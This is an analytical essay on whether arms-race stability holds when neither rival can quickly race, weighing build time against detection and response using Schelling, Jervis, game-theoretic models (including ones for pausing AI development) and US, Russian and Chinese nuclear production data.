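# Would it be stable if neither side could race? Build time, detection and response in arms competition

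## The question, and the terms it needs

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up a weapon or military technology because each worries about what the other has or will soon have. A state's *racing capability* is the plants, stocks, people and knowledge that let it build up the weapon quickly once it decides to. Some states maintain much of this capability without using it, while others let it decay. If two rivals both lacked it, they might never race, or they might only start later.

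A short argument for stability appeared in an online discussion of American nuclear modernization, the renewal of ageing warheads and the factories that make them. The opening post suggested that a state which keeps the ability to race gives its rival a reason not to cheat on a treaty. A commenter found this plausible but saw an opposing effect, since one state's ability to race might lead the other to acquire the same ability even without a treaty violation. Once either state had it, that state might race in secret until it was ahead, or so fast that the other never got properly started. The commenter thought that if neither side currently had the ability, the situation "might be fairly stable". That could hold if the ability took some time to build and the other side could detect the building early enough to respond with sanctions, a targeted strike or by building up its own ability.

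The commenter then asked the post's author whether this seemed accurate, so it is a conjecture and not a worked-out position. The commenter was almost certainly MichaelA, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, because the comment links to the commenter's own notes on a book by the economist Thomas Schelling, and MichaelA wrote *Notes on Schelling's “Strategy of Conflict” (1960)*. The comment was probably posted on 17 March 2021.

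The commenter also compared two cowboys who carry guns but have not drawn them with two who have no guns but could go and buy some. The second pair seems to have more chances to calm things down, and less to fear from nerves and hair-triggers.

The commenter suspected an overlap with Schelling, and there is one. Schelling (1980) also describes a gunfight in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. With an Old West revolver, either man could kill the other, but it was not certain that both would die, so whoever shot first had the advantage. If each could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain much by going first. Schelling's remedy leaves both men armed and protects their ability to shoot back, whereas the commenter's puts the guns in a shop down the road. Schelling's guns also represent weapons, while in the commenter's picture a holstered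 gun represents racing capability and drawing it represents racing. Two states could therefore own large arsenals and still count as gunless in the commenter's sense if neither could quickly add to them.

### Four situations

The cowboys illustrate two of the positions that a pair of rivals can be in. There are two more.

The rivals may already be racing. The United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union had 25, according to Michael Gerson's history of early nuclear strategy, a chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Two years later the figures were 1,169 and 120.

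Both sides may also be able to race but hold back. The American government described its side of this situation in February 2026, after the expiry of New START, the treaty that had capped American and Russian strategic weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States retained undeployed nuclear capacity that it could use if the president directed. The Cipher Brief's *After New START, America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy* puts that reserve at about 1,900 stored warheads and bombs.

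One side may be able to race while the other cannot. Panelists at the Brookings Institution discussed something close to this, apparently at the event that prompted the forum post. According to Brookings' *Experts discuss the politics of New START and strategic nuclear modernization*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig expected the treaty to survive until 2021 because America's nuclear infrastructure still needed work, which left the country poorly placed to race Russia. Another panelist, the former official Madelyn Creedon, said the United States had kept extra warheads as a hedge because it was unsure of its infrastructure.

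Finally, both sides may currently lack the capability to race. A state that wanted more weapons would then have to acquire the plants and people before putting them to work, whereas a state that already had the capability would only have to put them to work. The *build time* is the time from the decision to acquire racing capability until it is usable. The forum claim is about this fourth situation, and most of its appeal comes from the extra step of acquiring the capability.

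### Why rivals might both hold back

Rivals who distrust each other can still prefer that both be less capable. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin based their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* on this idea. They defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to cut the political and economic costs of preparing for it, so arms control doesn't have to mean fewer weapons. George Perkovich quotes their definition in Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft's *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*.

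The idea was stranger at the time than it sounds now. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate over some things, as the political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, but Schelling and Halperin located the common interest in military policy itself, where most people assumed the conflict was sharpest. Schelling argued in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted 2005), that the common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and that giving up some capability for surprise attack may be a good bargain if it denies the same capability to the other side. The forum claim is very close to this argument, with racing capability in place of surprise attack.

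A simple game makes the bargain more exact. Two rivals each choose to hold back or build, so either both hold back, one builds alone, or both build. A British army memorandum of 1903, reproduced in a footnote in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), compares such outcomes for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line to Seistan and Russia did nothing, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would roughly cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for little or no gain. The memorandum favoured building but, as Jervis observes, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

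What the rivals should do depends on how they rank the outcomes. Jervis uses two standard rankings, shown here from side A's point of view, with 1 as best.

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| A builds, B holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both build | 3 | 3 |
| A holds back, B builds | 4 | 4 |

An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither side gains by changing course alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side does better by building while the other holds back. If the rivals play only once, both build and end up with their third choice, when mutual restraint would have given both their second. The Stag Hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag together or desert to chase a rabbit. In this game mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual building, since neither side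 wants to be the only one holding back.

The forum claim can be read as describing how to turn the worse game into the better one. Suppose both states rank the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but building takes long enough, and is detected early enough, that the other side always responds in time. Then neither state can gain the advantage of building alone. A state that starts building can expect an arms race, sanctions or a ruined plant, all of which are worse for it than mutual restraint. For the same reason, its rival need not fear being left behind.

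On the defensive side, Jervis argues that a state that would lose little by being exploited does not have to choose at the same moment as its rival. It can wait to see what the rival does and still survive. His example is the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash American programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while advocates thought that a Soviet bomb first would mean near-certain catastrophe. In the general bargain he describes, each player would give up its own power to defect if the others were similarly restrained, but has an interest in keeping that power if they are not.

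### What "stable" can mean

"Stable" is the word in the forum claim that needs the most care. Gerson writes that strategists have never agreed on how to define or measure it, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, finds that the term meant different things to different people from the beginning. At least four meanings matter for two rivals that cannot race.

One is the equilibrium just described, in which neither side gains by starting to build alone. This is the weakest of the four, as the Stag Hunt shows. Restraint is everyone's first choice in that game, yet Jervis lists several ways it can collapse. A hunter may misunderstand the situation, lose self-control at the sight of a rabbit, or suspect that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to desert, which gives the first hunter more reason to desert too.

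Stability can also mean tolerance of error and false alarm. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling traces the term to elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance and an unstable one quickly collapses. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he gives the example of a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, when each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire slightly more than 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. At the higher numbers a few hidden missiles change almost nothing, and Schelling concludes that neither side need panic at falling a little behind. Rivals that could not race would have to get this margin for error from time instead of numbers, since misreading a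 satellite photograph of a factory matters less if there are months in which to look again.

*Crisis stability* is a narrower term for the absence of pressure to act first when war seems likely. According to Gerson, early discussions of "stability" were almost entirely about this. Jervis explains that if striking first brings a large advantage and war looks close to inevitable, even a peaceful state may rationally attack, because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Two states with no weapons to strike with might be calmer, or they might feel a similar pressure to start building first. Schelling feared something close to this when he wrote that arms races could be more violent the lower the level of arms from which they began.

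The fourth meaning is durability as technology and governments change. Changing technology has already undermined the missile arithmetic. According to MichaelA's notes, Schelling's conclusion is false when missiles carry several warheads each, because one missile can then destroy more than one enemy missile. Schelling expected such changes, and wrote in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* that a warning satellite that seems friendly one year may look the next year like a targeting aid for a surprise attack. Governments also change, and Jervis notes that leaders who sincerely favour the status quo cannot bind their successors to it.

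A situation can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. Two rivals might have nothing to gain from starting alone in an ordinary year but strong reason to start in a crisis, or they might stay calm for a decade until a new production method cut the build time to weeks. The forum claim therefore needs a separate test for each sense.

### The argument in premises

The case for stability begins from two rivals who both lack racing capability. In its simplest form it runs:

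1. Racing capability takes a long time to build.
2. The other side would see the building early. That is, the *detection delay*, the time from the start of a build-up until the other side has evidence it is willing to act on, would be short compared with the build time.
3. The other side could then answer in time. It could impose sanctions, strike the new facilities, or begin a *counter-build-up*, which means building the same capability itself. Its *response time*, which includes the time it needs to decide, would be short enough for the answer to take effect before the builder gained a *decisive lead*, one large enough to coerce or defeat the other side before it caught up.
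4. Therefore neither side gains by starting to build, and the situation is a stable equilibrium.

The premises must all hold, because a long build time helps a rival only if it detects the plant before it is running and can agree on what to do about it. Of the three kinds of response, a strike or effective sanctions would stop or slow the builder, while a counter-build-up would remove only the builder's lead. The builder would keep its new plant, so both sides would end up able to race, and restraint would already have broken down.

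The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because they describe what would happen to a state that started building, while deterrence depends on what its leaders expect to happen. Even if all three premises were true, a government might start building if it thought it could hide the work or that its rival was too divided to respond. A government might also start if its leaders put their own survival in office ahead of the country's safety, which the forum comment itself raised as a danger of letting states keep the ability to race.

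## The condition for stability: build time against detection and response

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on the other side responding in time, and the deadline depends on which response it chooses. A strike or sanctions must take effect before the new plants are working, while a counter-build-up must begin before the builder is too far ahead to catch.

### Two deadlines

Suppose a state secretly decides to acquire racing capability. If its rival wants to stop the build-up, it needs

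detection delay + response time < build time.

A counter-build-up has a different deadline, set by the builder's *head start*, meaning how many months ahead it is when the rival begins to build. The head start equals the detection delay plus the time the rival takes to decide. If both sides build at the same speed, the rival stays that far behind, and it is safe only if

head start < decisive lead,

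with the decisive lead also measured in months.

In an invented example, a state needs 36 months to build its plants. Its rival has usable evidence after 10 months and takes 4 more to decide what to do. A strike takes another month to prepare, so it hits the plants in month 15, 21 months before they would be finished. Sanctions take 24 months to take effect, so they work only in month 38, two months too late. If the rival builds plants of its own, it starts 14 months behind. That is soon enough if the builder would need an 18-month lead to coerce the rival, but not if a 12-month lead would be enough.

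Now suppose the evidence arrives only in month 30, with everything else unchanged.

| Answer | Evidence in month 10 | Evidence in month 30 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Month 15, in time | Month 35, barely in time | Month 36 |
| Sanctions | Month 38, too late | Month 58, too late | Month 36 |
| Counter-build-up | 14-month head start | 34-month head start | Decisive lead |

In principle, the rival can still strike in time, but a one-month delay would use up the whole margin. If the evidence had come early, the rival could have spent a year checking whether the site was really an arms plant. Because the evidence comes late, the rival has to strike on its first reading of it or give up the option. The second version therefore passes the timing test but fails the test of tolerating error and false alarm.

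Build time doesn't appear in the second condition. If the plants took ten years to build, and detection and decision still took 14 months, the head start would still be 14 months. A long build time is therefore much more direct help to a rival that can strike or impose sanctions than to one that can only respond by building. It may still help the second kind of rival indirectly, since a longer project gives more chances for a leak, and a richer country might use the time to catch up by building faster.

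How much a 14-month lead matters depends on how much the plants produce. At five warheads a month, the builder would have 70 new ones before its rival had its first new one. Those 70 would matter little to a rival that already had thousands, but a great deal to one that had none.

The first condition is also slightly too strict. Sanctions that take effect in month 38 would stop the plants after only two months of operation, by which time they would have produced ten warheads. The *response window*, the period in which a response can still prevent a decisive lead, may therefore extend past the end of construction. How far it extends depends on how quickly the plants' output accumulates and whether the response can undo what they have already produced.

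### Earlier versions of the test

Officials have judged arms treaties by similar conditions for decades. The American negotiator Paul Nitze gave a well-known definition of effective verification at Senate hearings on the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. He considered verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Hafemeister, 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Nitze's "militarily significant" serves much the same purpose as the decisive lead, because it allows for cheating that is too small to matter. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) offers a looser test, based on whether timely remedies could reverse the damage from a violation.

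The CIA's deputy director used the same idea in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. The deputy director conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but argued that it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases unseen, and that without testing, training and maintenance the missiles would give it no significant capability. The United States did miss some missiles. According to Hafemeister, it learned only in 1990 that the Soviet Union had passed a total of 72 SS-23s to three allies. This failure of detection was tolerable mainly because the number was small, about 4 percent of the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty.

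In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Otherwise, a state could build its plants in steps too small to alarm anyone until most of the build time had passed.

American law contains a version of the first condition. Under the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, officials approving certain new foreign facilities to separate plutonium from American-supplied fuel must give foremost consideration to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of any diversion, "well in advance" of when the other state could turn the material into a bomb. The law doesn't specify how many months "well in advance" means, although that interval is the time available for a response.

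The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear material, does use numbers. It estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb:

- Seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal.
- One to three weeks for purified compounds of these materials.
- One to three months if the material is still in spent fuel.
- Three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

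These estimates assume a state with racing capability, meaning one that already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes and has finished the non-nuclear parts. A state without that capability would also need time to build the plants.

Planners can easily forget to allow time for a response, as the agency's figures also show. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. But if detection takes that long, the evidence arrives when the metal parts are ready and only final assembly remains. That leaves almost no time to stop a state that doesn't fear exposure, although the risk of detection may still deter others.

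### When detection is uncertain

In the invented example the evidence arrived in a known month, but in reality neither side knows when it will arrive, if at all. A state that attempts *breakout*, which means abandoning restraint to gain a lead, is therefore gambling.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival detects the breakout in time and answers it. Three payoffs matter to the state that is tempted. It gets C if both sides keep to restraint, T if it breaks out and its rival never answers, and R if the answer comes and the two end up in a contested race. Assume that T is the best of these and R the worst. Breaking out is then worth pR + (1 − p)T on average, and restraint pays at least as well if

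p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The top of the fraction is what the state gains by cheating undetected instead of complying. The bottom is the difference between cheating undetected and being caught. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of how two countries might pause advanced AI development, uses C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0. This makes the fraction 0.7/2.2, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

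That is surprisingly low, and it depends heavily on the payoffs. If an unanswered breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, because it brought lasting dominance, the required chance would rise to 83 percent. If getting caught left the state with 0 instead of 1.0, perhaps because a strike had wrecked its plants, the required chance would fall to 22 percent. The rival's will to respond matters just as much, since a rival that acted on good evidence only half the time would need a 64 percent chance of finding it.

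Poor detection can also endanger a state that hasn't cheated. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a state that can invest in a large and rapid shift of power. If the investment is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. But if it may go undetected, the state may be tempted to present the shift as an accomplished fact. Its adversaries know this and may strike without conclusive evidence, because failing to detect an investment doesn't prove there isn't one.

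### What monitoring has to achieve, and what it may cost

In a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, the two countries must also pay for detection. A leader and a follower, six months apart, have agreed to pause AI development. Both already have *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, so they are like the cowboys with holstered guns. The leader has time to respond because the follower must first catch up. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would draw level in 12 months, so the leader stays ahead only if it detects this and restarts its own work in less than that time.

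The game covers a single review period, in which each government either pauses or advances. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally if both pause or both advance. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value, and its probability is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

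| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival never answers (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries rank the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring they both race. All the numbers are illustrative, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The 32 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much detection a real treaty would need. The model is more useful for showing which changes would make an agreement easier or harder.

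Monitoring intensity, *m*, is the average number of findings per month that a secret advance would produce. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to the detection threshold gives the minimum monitoring that deters:

m = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With Gan's payoffs the logarithm is 0.383. For a 12-month window the floor is about 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. Inspections at this rate can deter a breakout that takes a year because findings come at random, and the chance of at least one within the 12 months is 32 percent.

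Monitoring intensity also has a ceiling. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the intensity, which comes to 0.86 at the floor. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and neither will spend more than that to secure a pause, so the intensity can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Here the floor is below the ceiling, so the two countries can agree. If monitoring cost twice as much, the ceiling would drop to 0.028, below the floor, and the countries could not agree, even though inspectors could in principle still deter cheating. At the original cost, an agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months, and Gan finds that the window shrinks while both sides hold back.

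The model can be extended to rivals that can't race. In the invented example, a state able to strike has a window of 31 months, which is the 36-month build time minus the five months it needs to decide and strike. If we use that window in the formula, keep the payoffs the same, and assume inspectors find construction sites as readily as secret AI work, the minimum detection rate falls to about 0.012 findings per month, and the cost of deterrence is 0.33 instead of 0.86. These reductions don't apply to a state that can respond only with a counter-build-up, because build time doesn't shorten the builder's head start.

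### Whether the answer is believable

Detection deters a country from building only if it expects its rival to respond. In Gan's game, the rival responds by restarting development. By then it has already spent the money on monitoring, so that expense doesn't affect its choice. A contested race is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6, so it restarts, which makes the threat credible.

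Restarting recovers a half share of control, worth 2, which the country keeps only if it survives the race. At a 60 percent chance of survival, the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 for the greater risk to everything else the country values. The threat is credible because the expected gain of 1.2 exceeds the total of 0.8.

If a race is more dangerous, the leader's threat to restart may not be credible. In the AI scenario on which Gan bases the simulations, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The expected gain from restarting would then fall to 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would rather keep waiting, and the follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Under those risks, the threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research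 during the pause has made a race safer.

Shared danger makes mutual restraint more valuable, but it also makes it less believable that a country would answer cheating by racing, so it may not hold an agreement together. Sanctions or a strike would avoid this particular problem, because the country using them doesn't have to join the race.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements that rely on tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips to verify how countries use the chips. In its model, the other side eventually detects a defection and races too, so the value of defecting depends on how much the first mover has gained by then. Mutual restraint is worth 1 and winning the race 1.5, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, defecting is better than mutual restraint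 only if the first mover's chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe occurs, exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent.

This is close to a probabilistic version of the second timing condition. Fast detection keeps the head start short and the odds near even, well below 74 percent, while slow detection raises them. But the result is fragile because it depends on the value of winning. If winning were worth 2, a 56 percent chance of it would be enough to make defection worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to catastrophe, which makes racing somewhat more tempting than their model suggests.

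### Deterrence is not assurance

Monitoring that gives a 32 percent chance of timely detection is just enough to deter a government that reasons as the model assumes. But not every government will reason that way, and one that attempts a breakout anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

An inspector therefore has two jobs, which *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) states separately: to deter violations, and to detect any that happen anyway as surely and as early as possible. Detection can cost far more than deterrence. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent over a 12-month window, Gan's two countries would need about 0.19 findings per month, which would cost each of them 5.2, while the agreement is worth only 1.5. Even at the highest spending both would accept, a breakout would succeed about 51 percent of the time. With the 31-month window of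 the invented example, the same spending would cut this to about 18 percent. A long build time may therefore do even more for assurance than for deterrence, at least for a state that can strike.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. A country that pauses while its rival advances gets 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it doesn't, which on average is less than the 1.0 it would get by racing from the start. Monitoring above the floor turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so restraint still depends on trust.

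Gan's payoffs determine how much trust is required. With monitoring at the floor, a country that is certain its rival will pause is indifferent between pausing and cheating, so any doubt makes racing the better choice. At the ceiling, pausing is better if the country thinks there is at least a 36 percent chance that its rival will pause too, but monitoring at that level costs as much as the agreement is worth. An agreement that can hold despite ordinary suspicion therefore needs monitoring between the floor and the ceiling, which is more than deterrence alone would require.

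## What racing capability consists of and how long it takes to build

The invented example treated build time as a single number, 36 months. Real states have no single build time, because they could field some new weapons within weeks and others only after opening a new factory. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, makes this point with the case of India, which set off a nuclear device in 1974 and called it a peaceful explosive. Two years later, Schelling asked in an article whether India "had" the bomb. He thought people who asked this cared about whether India had the expertise, staff, laboratories and equipment to make a weapon if it decided to, more than whether it had a finished one in a storeroom. Switzerland, he suggested, similarly didn't really have an army, but "it could have one tomorrow if it decided today".

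On this view, we want to know how many weapons a government could mobilize, of what yield, and by when. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. Schelling guessed that a disarmed India, having made weapons before, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

Being unable to race is therefore a matter of degree. Every industrial state has some schedule, but schedules differ in how long they stay flat and how steeply they then climb. The forum comment's scenario of two rivals without racing capability can only mean that both schedules stay flat for longer than detection and response would take.

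How many weapons a state could add, and by when, depends on several layers of capability. For nuclear arms, these are stored warheads, stored materials and parts, working production lines, the plants that house them, skilled people and, at the bottom, knowledge. Each layer has its own delay, and a state in a hurry would draw on the quickest first.

### Warheads already in store

The quickest way to add a deployed warhead is to take one out of storage and load it. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but didn't limit their reserves. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates what each country could add from existing stocks now that the treaty has expired.

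| Where the warheads would go | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber bases | 480 | 386 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 950 | 352 | Months (about six for the US fleet) |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 376 | Years |

The differences in timing come from logistics. Many of the American weapons for bombers are in an underground store in New Mexico, and trucks could move them to the bomber bases in weeks. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that submarines have to return to port on a rotating schedule before crews can load them. Land-based missiles would take longest because the United States is short of the necessary facilities and workers. Once loading was finished, the United States could have as many as 3,500 deployed warheads and Russia about 2,800.

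The Russian numbers are less certain because much less about Russia's forces is public. Knox puts Russia on a similar timetable, but some analysts think it could add thousands more warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, believes the Russians "have the capacity and experience to succeed" in a rapid loading campaign, according to FP4A's *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026).

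The treaty did little to slow the quickest step. It counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so the United States could have moved all 480 weapons to its bomber bases without violating it. The treaty did more to limit launchers, allowing each side at most 800, including those not in service. FAS's *The Aftermath* explains that this limit was meant to prevent a breakout. So when the forum commenter was writing in 2021, both countries were far from the gunless position, even though the United States could not make new warheads in quantity.

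### Materials and parts

A state that has loaded its whole reserve needs new warheads to expand its arsenal further. The United States has had the most trouble with the *pit*, the plutonium core that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. It might not need to make new pits at first, because it keeps those from dismantled warheads. *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece against new production, puts the number stored at the Pantex plant in Texas at over 15,000, including more than 5,000 suitable for a strategic reserve. If those figures are roughly right, a shortage of new pits would not by itself stop an American build-up.

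A warhead built around an old pit still needs other parts, some of which degrade over time. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, decays at about 5 percent a year, according to Scheber's *Responsive Infrastructure* (2025). A state that stopped making tritium would lose half its supply to decay in a little over 12 years. The United States still produces it in a power reactor in Tennessee, but Scheber does not expect the replacement for one ageing tritium-handling plant until about 2034.

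Plutonium itself doesn't constrain the United States or Russia, which both stopped making it for weapons long ago because they had more than enough. China also stopped, in the late 1980s, but outsiders estimate that its stock is small. The Pentagon put China's arsenal in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024, or growth of about 100 a year unless the earlier estimate was too low. It expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Growth far beyond that would probably require new plutonium, and the two fast reactors China has been building at Xiapu may be partly for producing it. If so, China's arsenal is growing quickly now but could level off later, unless those reactors and the plants to process their fuel are ready in time.

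### Production lines and plants

Scheber reports that the United States made between 1,000 and 2,000 pits a year at the height of the Cold War. Its pit factory at Rocky Flats in Colorado closed abruptly in 1989 for breaking regulations, and the country has not made pits regularly since.

US law requires the capacity to make 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, plans to make 30 at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 at Savannah River in South Carolina, but it will miss the date. *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, found that NNSA had neither a complete schedule nor a full cost estimate. GAO identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs. As of April 2026, NNSA had still not produced an estimate that met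 GAO's standards.

The schedules and cost estimates have changed since then. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), NNSA's fastest plan would bring Los Alamos to 30 pits a year by December 2028. NNSA originally expected Savannah River to cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion and to be complete between 2032 and 2035. GAO reports that the main building alone may cost over $22 billion, with completion in September 2035 or later. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026), NNSA settled on $23.5 billion for the building in October 2026 and authorized full construction.

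NNSA is also trying to make pits faster. A February 2026 memo set a target of 60 pits a year at Los Alamos by the end of 2028, according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang 2026). The memo also mentions 100 pits. Liang reads this as a yearly rate the plant should be able to reach, but the wording quoted by ExchangeMonitor could equally mean a total. In August the head of the agency spoke of 100 pits by December 2028 but didn't say how many had been completed, according to *Williams* (Salem 2026).

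Even the faster plan would produce few pits compared with the number of weapons in reserve. If Los Alamos starts production at the beginning of 2029, it will have made 210 pits by the end of 2035 at 30 a year, or 420 at 60 a year. Trucks could take more than 420 weapons from the reserve to the bomber bases within weeks of an order.

Russia never shut down its production in this way. Knox quotes a 2019 assessment by Robert Ashley, then head of American military intelligence, that Russia can "process thousands of warheads annually". The war in Ukraine may have reduced this capacity. "Process" could include refurbishing or dismantling old warheads, so the figure can't be read as a count of new ones. Still, a country that regularly handles warheads on this scale has the production lines and workers that the United States is trying to recreate.

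### Upkeep or racing capability?

The new American plants may not count as racing capability. A state that intends to keep its weapons must eventually replace them, and it would use the same factory to do that as to build more. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, think replacement is not urgent. Existing pits are about 37 to 48 years old, and in 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, judged that most would last at least a century. Spaulding and Asplund conclude that the United States needs new warheads for its land-based missiles only if it wants to put more on each one. Scheber, by contrast, doubts that 80 pits a year will be enough in the long run and wants both sites to be able to expand.

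The United States has about 3,700 warheads that it hasn't retired, by the figures in Knox. Replacing all their pits at 80 a year would take 46 years, and the oldest pits have about 52 years left if they last exactly a century. So 80 a year is close to a reasonable pace for upkeep. But *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft environmental study of April 2026 also considers 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River, though the stated policy is still 30 and 50. At the combined rate of 205 a year, replacing the pits in the whole stockpile would take only 18 years, which would leave a great deal of spare capacity for a build-up.

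A nuclear state would find it hard to give up racing capability completely while it keeps its weapons. It could agree to build only small plants, but a small plant still has trained workers, proven processes and a design that engineers can copy.

### How long a plant really takes

NNSA chose Savannah River in 2018, so the plant will take at least 17 years from decision to completion. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is taking even longer. Planning began in 2004, and GAO reports that full operation is now due in 2034. Until then, the agency will keep using a building from 1945.

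I would not read these as the times a frightened government would need.

Construction of Rocky Flats began in 1951, and the plant was making weapon parts by 1953, during an intense arms race and under much looser safety rules. GAO traces many of the recent overruns to poor management by contractors, late or faulty work by suppliers, and rising prices. Money and urgency could fix some of these problems. A rival estimating its warning time should probably assume that a new plant would take a few years, even if peacetime projects have taken longer.

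The long delays come much more from creating production lines than from running them. Where a line already exists, work can run ahead of schedule. NNSA (2026) announced in September that Oak Ridge had finished a set of components for the B61-13 bomb seven months early.

### People and knowledge

When Rocky Flats closed and its pit work moved to Los Alamos, buying the equipment and hiring the experts was not enough to reproduce a process that had worked for decades. Los Alamos used the same welding machines for the same tasks, with some of the same operators, but the welds were unacceptable. Scheber explains that the cause was the difference in air pressure between the two sites, which nobody had expected to matter.

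A shortage of skilled people can also delay a plant before it opens. GAO found that difficulty hiring qualified design engineers was one reason Savannah River's final design might be six months late. To save time later, the site is building a full-scale training centre without nuclear material, where operators can learn the work before the plant is complete (Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, *SRS begins early construction on SRPPF training facility*, 2025).

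It is harder to estimate how long design knowledge takes to build. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, and NNSA requires its Nevada site to be able to conduct a simple test within 36 months. John Hopkins, a former director of nuclear testing at Los Alamos, argued in 2017 that the necessary knowledge comes only from doing tests and was almost gone. The agency replies that its smaller experiments in Nevada maintain the main skills. The disagreement matters most for new designs, since a state that copies an old, proven warhead may not need a test.

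Craft skills fade within a working lifetime if nobody uses them. Knowledge of a weapon's physics, and of the fact that it works, lasts much longer. A country could therefore lose years of readiness through neglect and still be further along than it was in 1940.

### A treaty designed around build time

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran was two to three months away. A year would give other governments time to notice a breakout and decide what to do, so the negotiators used that build time to work out how much enrichment equipment Iran could have.

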